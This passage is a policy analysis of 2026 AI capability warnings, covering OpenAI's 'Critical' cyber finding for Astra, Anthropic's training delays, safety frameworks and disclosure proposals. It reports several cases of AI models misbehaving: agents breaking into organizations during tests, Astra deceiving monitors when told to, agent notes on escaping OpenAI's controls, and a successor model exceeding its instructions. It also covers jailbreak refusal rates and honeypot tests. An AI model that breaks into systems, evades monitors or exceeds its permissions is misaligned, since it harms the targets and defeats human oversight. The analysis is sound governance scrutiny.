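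OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. This was four days before it told the public that Astra itself had reached "Critical". On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

#### The evidence for "Critical"

OpenAI based that finding on automated tests and expert-supervised attacks. In the test built from recently disclosed flaws, Astra got better results than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text, which makes each attempt cheaper. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-supervised attacks, it broke out of the hardened browser and took control of the computer. Separately, it started from an account with few privileges and gained full control of the operating system.

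OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws from the automated test to the software's maintainers, who were among the few outsiders to receive information specific enough to act on. They received it because OpenAI had tested the model, and they would have needed it even without a public warning.

OpenAI also reported that, in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve, although OpenAI has other filters that may catch what the model lets through. Attackers can also try more than once, and the published rate does not measure how often repeated attempts would succeed.

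To test whether a model might act on its own, OpenAI built a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident. It added honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If Astra took the decoys for real targets, this is good evidence of better behavior, but it is much weaker evidence if Astra recognized them as a test. OpenAI's own experiments had also shown that Astra could deceive its monitors when told to.

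#### A restricted release

OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on September 3 but limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Forlini that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, which the company declined to name. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for defensive security work.

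Attackers may have had to wait longer than 27 days for the abilities behind the warning, or to get them from another developer. On September 3, a criminal with an ordinary account gained access to a version of Astra that was supposed to refuse such work. The chosen testers, meanwhile, could start looking for flaws in their own systems. If defenders use an early start, it helps them more than a few extra days of warning.

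Other defenders got less. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to get in the way of some legitimate security work at first. Hugging Face had already run into this problem in July, when it tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack and they refused. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards, because it regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

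In December 2025, Axios described "Critical" as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model to the public two days after it was found to be "Critical". OpenAI's framework allows this if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and the company judged that they did. A reader relying on the Axios description would have expected the finding to stop the release.

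### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release began, news broke that the company had halted the new model's rollout. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and says the company needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorized behavior.

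The "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds describe what a model is able to do, not what it does without permission. Two models with the same cyberattack score would fall under the same threshold, even though one could exceed its instructions far more often than the other. OpenAI had reported that Astra was its most aligned model to date, but within a month a later version was less well behaved.

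The two strongest steps that any developer took in these cases were shelving a model and deactivating the unreleased model involved in the July attack. Researchers' concerns about a model's conduct led to the first step and the attack led to the second, so neither followed from a public capability warning.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. Its staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

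On November 30, Amodei announced a further delay, and press reports disagreed about whether Anthropic was delaying the model's release or its training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described six more weeks before the release of a finished model. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also referred to a release. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, said that Anthropic was delaying training.

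The Associated Press was right about the six weeks. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off "the pretraining of our next model" from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on LessWrong, an online forum. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data, so a model that has not been through it cannot be close to release.

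The confusion arose because Anthropic had paused some releases as well. Amodei described that pause in a different passage, which Johnson quotes, and gave it no fixed length. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly reported two separate steps. The essay in fact describes four restrictions:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Amodei's reason |
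|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect harmful use, were below the standard that more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
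| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training | An experiment in slowing the use of AI to build its own successors |

None of this was a capability warning. Anthropic explained its actions only after taking them. Amodei did not say that a model was near a particular threshold, and he denied that any incident had caused the delay to pretraining. Outsiders could infer that Anthropic had models too capable for its existing misuse classifiers, but not what those models could do or which defenders should prepare.

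Anthropic had also told investors before it told the wider public. Tech Trenches reports that the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, 35 days before the essay, mentioned a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also confirmed a delay to pretraining for an Axios report published on November 24, six days before the essay, according to a summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

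#### How much the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. By that estimate, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks in late 2025.

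The late start to pretraining did not necessarily set Anthropic back six weeks. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and computing power for later stages of their training anyway. If so, it may have lost much less time than that. Another commenter pointed to sacrifices that are harder to dismiss, including moving researchers from improving the models to safety work. Scripps News also reported that Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights.

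Tech Trenches raises the simpler objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the actual one. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The inference is reasonable, and the prospectus is better evidence than the essay. It supports the claim that Anthropic postponed a training run, but not any particular estimate of how much the company would otherwise have done in those weeks.

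Anthropic's shares, listed on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence about what the market thought of the delay because, according to Tech Trenches, an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic also still had recent products to sell, having released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9.

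Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He did not publish a test for sufficient progress, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether training resumes because the safeguards are ready or because competitors are catching up.

### Who acted

OpenAI was the main party to act after each of its three warnings. When it looked back on the biology warning in August 2026, it listed only its own measures. After the December warning, it strengthened its cyber safeguards from one launch to the next, and in August 2026 it restricted work on Astra and then access to it.

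Some of this would have happened without any announcement. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for a "High" or "Critical" model, and the Hugging Face incident had given the company a strong reason to improve its security. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI did not say how many weeks were due to each cause. The public warning might have added pressure to take the extra time, but that is a guess.

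The US government, at least, knew about the Astra finding. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. The administration had briefed companies that same week on a planned process for evaluating models before release, so that work was under way before the warning. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website, reported on August 10 that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. It also described recent security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which were reason enough for lawmakers to act without a preliminary test result.

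Companies and agencies may have responded in private. A bank that updates its software sooner because of a warning has no reason to announce it, and a security agency may have good reason to keep its response secret. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that nobody outside OpenAI acted, but it does mean no one can yet show that a warning led defenders to reduce the risk.

### What outsiders cannot know

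Outsiders usually cannot tell how long a developer knew about a worrying result before it published a warning. OpenAI said when it reached its conclusion about Astra, but not when it reached the conclusions behind its 2025 warnings. If it had held those results for a month before publishing them, the public would have had a month less warning before release, and outsiders could not have told from the published dates.

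Developers also don't publish their release schedules. Without Astra's original release date, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how late it was. The lead time is easier to measure, but it shows only how long people had to prepare. A model released 27 days after a warning may have been delayed by two months or not at all.

Outsiders also can't see what unreleased models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was outgrowing human control. According to Business Today, these sources described models far more capable than the public ones and said researchers had not found reliable ways to control them. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Two dozen people may not be typical of two large companies, and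 readers can't check claims about models they can't use. Still, such reports are sometimes the only public notice of an unreleased model's abilities.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not automatically make it safe. The July attack supports this, since one of the models involved had never been released. The danger of such harm begins when staff first give a model tools and a task, so lead time should be measured to that point rather than to release. OpenAI was already running Astra in that way when it issued the warning on August 7, so by that measure the public had no lead time.

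## Whether a warning counts as governance

The regulation scholars Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin offer a test that fits this question in *The Government of Risk* (2001). They describe the regulation of any hazard as a control system with three parts, which set a standard, gather information about what is happening, and change behavior that falls short of the standard. In a household thermostat, these are the chosen temperature, the thermometer and the boiler switch. If the switch is disconnected, the room stays cold even though the thermometer is still accurate.

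A capability warning does the thermometer's job. Whether it governs anything depends on who holds the other two parts.

| Part | What it means for dangerous capabilities | Who did it when OpenAI warned about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Writing the capability threshold and the safeguards it calls for | OpenAI |
| Gathering information | Testing the model and judging the results | OpenAI, with outside testers it planned to bring in |
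| Changing behavior | Delaying, restricting or better protecting the model | OpenAI, though California can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own safety framework |

OpenAI appears in every row, but that doesn't settle whether a warning counts as governance, because companies can bind themselves. A promise governs a company if the company keeps it when it would rather not. The harder cases are those where the promise becomes expensive to keep or its wording is unclear.

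### The case that warnings govern

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on these commitments, because they burden developers only if the ability appears.

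Some evidence suggests that these commitments work inside companies. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build better misuse classifiers, because it had to block dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard. OpenAI's finding about Astra likewise led to new monitoring the next day. In both cases, however, a conclusion inside the company triggered the action. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion and imposed the same monitoring without telling anyone, so publication adds something only if outsiders use the information.

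A public warning can help outsiders hold a company to its published commitments. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated its cyberattack capability as "High", the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release with the safeguards that OpenAI's framework lists for that level and accused the company of leaving some out. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires major developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project could hardly have made its case if OpenAI had not disclosed the "High" rating.

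State officials can also use the public record. In August 2026, they told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Such laws commonly cover misleading statements, so a published safety promise could become evidence. But the letter quotes what appear to be press reports for the warning signs before the July break-in. One described an AI agent's notes explaining how other agents could escape OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's capability warnings had not mentioned anything like this.

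Governments sometimes use disclosure as a form of regulation. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil found in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that this works when people can easily use the information in choices they already make, and when the company notices those choices and responds. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, post hygiene grades, which lets diners avoid dirty kitchens and gives owners a reason to clean them. The color-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did much worse because they gave people little to act on.

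The restaurant grades work because diners can protect themselves by avoiding dirty kitchens. Capability warnings lack this mechanism. Most people at risk from a model that can break into well-defended systems are not its customers, and a customer who learns of this ability may want the model more. Pressure on the developer would have to come from governments, investors or other developers.

Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. After two and a half years, it concluded that this had mostly not happened. Its models had come close to thresholds without clearly passing them, which left it with a weak case for persuading others. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not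 show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

The frameworks themselves had more influence. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls such frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the frameworks were general promises about future models, and it is harder to find a law or an order that followed from a warning about a particular model.

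### The developer as author and judge

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room a developer has to interpret its own rule. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment to put in place before large-scale internal use of a model rated "High" in cyberattack. OpenAI said it needed these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

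OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with," which appears in the framework's column describing the risk, not in the column listing the safeguards. A plain reading favors the Midas Project, although the drafters may have meant the safeguards to apply only to the risk described beside them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear. OpenAI called it ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that came with the model.

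OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the same document where it reported following it. It also admitted, according to Nolan, that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so no outside authority has publicly said who was right.

A similar argument followed the Hugging Face break-in, over the "Critical" threshold. Calvin told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" one that met it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed and pointed out that the models had spent a weekend trying different lines of attack and chained several zero-day exploits. He conceded that the wording let OpenAI argue otherwise, because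 one of the threshold's two conditions requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the break-in may not have included the most severe.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. Two weeks later, in its warning about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High". It did not explain how that rating fitted what the models had just done. OpenAI therefore gave the public a "Critical" warning about Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, but no warning about the models that had carried it out.

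The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* repeats former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's objection to developers grading their own homework, and adds that they also write the grading standards. The group says that when a safety commitment gets in the way of a release, developers usually put the release first. It is an advocacy group and chose its examples to make that point, and OpenAI disputes at least one of them. Newman and colleagues draw a more general comparison with food and medicines, where the law does not let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. They also don't consider the developers' industry bodies independent, because nearly all of those bodies' funding comes from the leading developers.

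### What OpenAI's framework requires at "Critical"

In her July article, Nolan reported that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model. The framework does use those words, but it requires the halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a "Critical" standard, so the halt can end once the company has written the standard. A separate provision requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a "Critical" model is in development. OpenAI must therefore do more than write the standard, but it also decides which safeguards are sufficient.

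OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run before it declared Astra "Critical".

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Until September 1, it had said only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and the framework's instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached that level. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, and OpenAI did add some. By August 7, it had security requirements that it could describe as its "Critical" standard. OpenAI also wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman presented the slowdown as keeping the company's old promise to act if capabilities outran safety.

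OpenAI probably complied with the letter of its framework, but the framework requires less than most readers would expect from the word "halt". Outsiders also cannot confirm that OpenAI complied. The framework refers readers to an appendix for examples of "High" safeguards but gives no such reference for "Critical" ones, and OpenAI's August and September posts described new controls without saying when a "Critical" standard took effect. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to "Critical" capabilities and that the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

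OpenAI had expected to fill that gap. Its 2025 framework says it expects to update the document before any of its models reaches "Critical". Yet OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company reasonably wants the framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what recent models can do. But it was revising the rule while deciding how the rule applied to a finished model.

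The rule had changed before. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI could still have released Astra under that rule, but only if it concluded that safeguards had lowered the model's score two levels, from "Critical" to "medium". The 2025 version requires OpenAI to conclude only that the safeguards are sufficient.

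Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself checks whether it has met all of them except the announcement.

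### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The third version, in force since February 24, 2026, no longer includes that pledge.

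The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a restraint if all the others did but would lose by accepting it alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time*, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance.

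Anthropic also gave a practical reason for dropping the pledge. It had left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023, and when it came to define them, some of the protections looked impossible for a single company. It cited a report by RAND, a policy research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than keeping it by defining the higher levels loosely enough to always meet them. But because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it became burdensome, it has not been shown to constrain anyone.

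The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises, for example, to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay a model, but only in two situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
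|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs |

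"Highly capable" here means, for now, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Neither of Anthropic's commitments applies in the case that worries it most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Under its own clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so neither will often have the proof it needs, and OpenAI's safeguards will usually stay in place while Anthropic's commitment to delay will usually not apply.

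Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. If the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Both are less involved in the release schedule than the executives are. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic published three more versions of it in the next three months.

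In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic's later conduct supports a less harsh judgment. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed the pretraining of its next model. But without the pledge, it could have gone ahead, and outsiders would have had no broken promise to cite.

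### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics think warnings mainly serve the companies that issue them. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, linked the warnings to the companies' coming share sales and their wish to shape their own safety rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects instead that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons.

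Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling OpenAI's models "rogue" after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. OpenAI had given the models a task and the access they needed to attempt it, and she thought the word obscured the faulty rewards and weak test environment behind the attack. If she is right, dramatic warnings can make an ordinary engineering failure look like an unavoidable property of powerful AI.

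Danger can be a selling point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and in the next sentence calls it the first to reach "Critical". A security company could see both as reasons to buy the model.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, answered the Associated Press by pointing to the company's pause in training its most advanced models. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's answer is better because delaying training costs money, unlike calling for regulation. Outsiders can also confirm some of the claims, since the maintainers who received Astra's two unreported flaws could check whether they were real. The Astra warning is therefore unlikely to be pure hype, although a true warning can still help sales.

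Some insiders have given warnings that are hard to explain as marketing. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Their fears seem sincere, but they concern AI in general and are not evidence that a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

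The charge of regulatory capture concerns the rules that companies ask for after raising the alarm. On August 21, two weeks after the Astra warning, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, said such requirements could become a "moat" that protects large companies from smaller ones. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it lobbied against the bill and told Governor Gavin Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

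Kimura also thought that the protections might be needed, and saw no contradiction between that view and his worry. Whether the worry is justified depends on how lawmakers write the rule. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups would be exempt from the new duties unless California lowered that threshold. The new duties would most affect a mid-sized competitor just above it.

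New York Assemblymember Alex Bores suspects that companies ask for rules in public and pay lobbyists to defeat them in private. OpenAI's record gives him some support, since the company opposed SB 53 before asking for a stronger version. By September 2026, the companies' warnings had achieved little at the federal level. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

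These objections are reasons for someone without a stake in the company to check a warning, and for lawmakers to consider who would pay for the rules that follow. None of them shows that a particular warning is false.

### False reassurance

Regular warnings can make silence look like good news. How much comfort silence deserves depends on how reliably developers warn. Suppose that there is a chance p that a developer has a model near a dangerous threshold, that it would announce this with probability w, and that it never gives a false alarm. If it says nothing, the remaining chance is:

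p × (1 − w) / (1 − p × w)

If p is 30% and the developer would warn nine times out of ten, silence lowers the chance to about 4%. If it would warn half the time, the chance is still about 18%. If it would warn only one time in five, the chance is about 26%, so the public learns almost nothing from its silence.

OpenAI warned before it released each of the models that it first treated as "High" in biology, "High" in cyberattack and "Critical" in cyberattack, so its silence before a release is some evidence that the model has not reached a new danger level. Its silence is much weaker evidence about models it keeps to itself, because OpenAI promises in the framework to publish results for "major deployments" but does not have to warn the public while a model is in development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said after the July break-in that the public could not rely on companies to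 volunteer what they know.

A warning can also give people false reassurance. Someone who read OpenAI's list of new precautions for Astra might have concluded that the company had dealt with the danger, but the precautions did not address a competitor's model with similar abilities or the unfixed software flaws that either model could exploit.

### Whether penalties would silence developers

Candor can backfire, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached "High" and was applying the label as a precaution. The Midas Project based its accusation on that label. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to wait for definitive evidence next time. The accusation did not stop OpenAI from warning about Astra six months later, but a fine might have a stronger effect.

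A simple comparison shows what penalties would have to do. Suppose that a warning costs a developer D in delays and scrutiny and brings it B in trust and goodwill. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the result with probability q and it pays a penalty F. A developer that cared only about money would warn if:

B + q × F > D

If a developer would lose $100 million more than it would gain by disclosing a result, and outsiders would discover one concealed result in ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter concealment. Penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars. Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would cut the necessary penalty to $200 million, so better detection could substitute for much larger fines.

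Employees are the most likely to discover a concealed result. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees can also report violations and request summaries of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information. These provisions make a concealed result more likely to be exposed without making an honest warning more burdensome.

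David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, rejected praise for OpenAI's openness about the July attack. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," he said. Regulators can act on his objection without punishing disclosure if they attach duties to the test result, whether or not the developer announces it. A developer could then escape the duties only by hiding the result and not getting caught. If the duties began only with an announcement, every developer would have a reason to delay it.

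SB 53 creates a subtler problem, because it holds developers to promises they write themselves. Johnston summarized its demands as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company that promises more can be accused of breaking more promises, so its lawyers will prefer short and vague ones. Anthropic already meets the law's requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover some of what the company says in its better-known policy.

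### What would turn a warning into governance

Someone other than the developer would have to set or at least approve the threshold, and the developer could not change it while deciding whether a model had crossed it. The developer could still propose improvements, which would take effect with the next model. OpenAI met neither requirement in August 2026.

The threshold would also need to trigger a response that outsiders could recognize. "Halt further development" doesn't specify which work stops or what allows it to restart. A better rule would list the activities that must stop, such as further training and internal use with tools, and the published safeguards required before each can resume. OpenAI came closest to this when it described its new monitoring and security controls, but only after the finding had made them urgent.

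Developers would have to give notice within a set time of reaching their conclusion. OpenAI published its warning about Astra in less than a day, which shows that a short deadline is feasible. With a deadline, a developer that stayed silent would either have found nothing or be breaking a rule. Someone outside the company would also have to see enough of the evidence to dispute the developer's conclusion, including a conclusion that a model is safe.

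If the developer did too little, someone else would need the authority to make it do more. California can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, but that doesn't help if the framework requires too little or the company has just rewritten it. The penalty for hiding a result would have to be much greater than what the company would lose by reporting it, and a company that warned in good faith but turned out to be wrong should pay no penalty.

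Finally, the same rule would have to bind every developer close to the frontier. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because there was no such rule, and its policy recommends that third parties judge all relevant developers' safety arguments. No American regulator can bind a Chinese company, so Bessent's objection would remain. But a national rule would remove the pressure OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other, and those two companies account for most of the delays and warnings so far.

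## Who must be told, and through what channel

A rule that requires developers to give notice also has to name who receives it. OpenAI published its August 2026 warning about Astra on its website, where a browser maker, a health agency, a rival developer and a criminal could all read it at the same time. Any detail useful to the browser maker, such as which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily, would also have helped the criminal.

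A public post is also not addressed to anyone, so no official has to acknowledge it, decide how serious it is, or record what happened next. If every agency assumes another is handling it, nothing gets done, even though no agency has neglected a duty.

Attackers can learn from even a vague post that an ability exists and which company's model is worth stealing. Defenders keep their head start only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get hold of a model that has it. OpenAI disclosed on August 7 that the ability existed. From then until it began releasing Astra on September 3, it relied on attackers being unable to get the model.

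Publication is still useful because a public notice can reach people officials would not have thought to contact. Watchdogs and state officials have also used OpenAI's public statements to hold it to its promises. It makes sense to send the details privately to those who can act, then publish a shorter notice soon afterwards.

In software security, someone who finds a flaw generally tells the software's maker in private, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. OpenAI followed the first step with the two unreported flaws that Astra found. But a capability has no single maker who can repair it. A model that can attack many browsers and operating systems concerns dozens of companies and several agencies, and the developer may not know who they all are.

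### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

In June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, researchers proposed Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a process that adapts software's disclosure practice to AI capabilities that can serve attack or defense. It adds a coordinator, an office that collects reports from whoever finds such a capability and passes them to the relevant defenders.

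The finder of a dangerous capability could be the developer's own testing staff, a contractor such as METR, a government evaluator, or an independent researcher who gets an alarming answer from a public model. The researchers wanted Congress to place the coordinator inside the US government and to require reports from the developers of the most advanced models. They did not settle on an agency to house the coordinator. One candidate was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already shared information about cyber threats with other agencies and private companies.

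The coordinator's staff would check what kind of danger a report describes and how urgent it is. The proposal borrows CISA's method of sorting software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". The researchers preferred this to a severity score out of ten, because the recipient cannot tell from a score what to do. They also wanted rough numbers attached to words such as "high", because one official might take "high" to mean ten deaths and another a thousand.

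Each report would then go to a working group with a lead agency. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattack, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle models that act on their own, because no agency had that job. The groups would also include companies and outside experts, so the coordinator could alert everyone concerned with one message. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

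What the defenders do depends on the danger. They might use the model itself to find and repair flaws in the software that runs power grids. If the model can design pathogens, DNA suppliers might need screening that detects dangerous functions, since a new design may not resemble any known pathogen.

None of this would cost much. The researchers estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Even with 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year.

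The researchers' worked example is less reassuring, because it depends on defenders having a year to prepare. In it, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies spend the next year repairing flaws, so when an adversary builds a similar model, it does little damage. By Amodei's account, the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so defenders may now have only three months. They would need the coordinator even more, but every step in the example would have to go faster.

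Developers have reasons to avoid such an office. They fear that officials will leak trade secrets, and that sharing test results with competitors will break antitrust law. Testers could also face prosecution if a model works out classified nuclear information. The proposal would therefore exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and keep the model's design, training data and training methods out of the reports, which also makes the reports less worth stealing.

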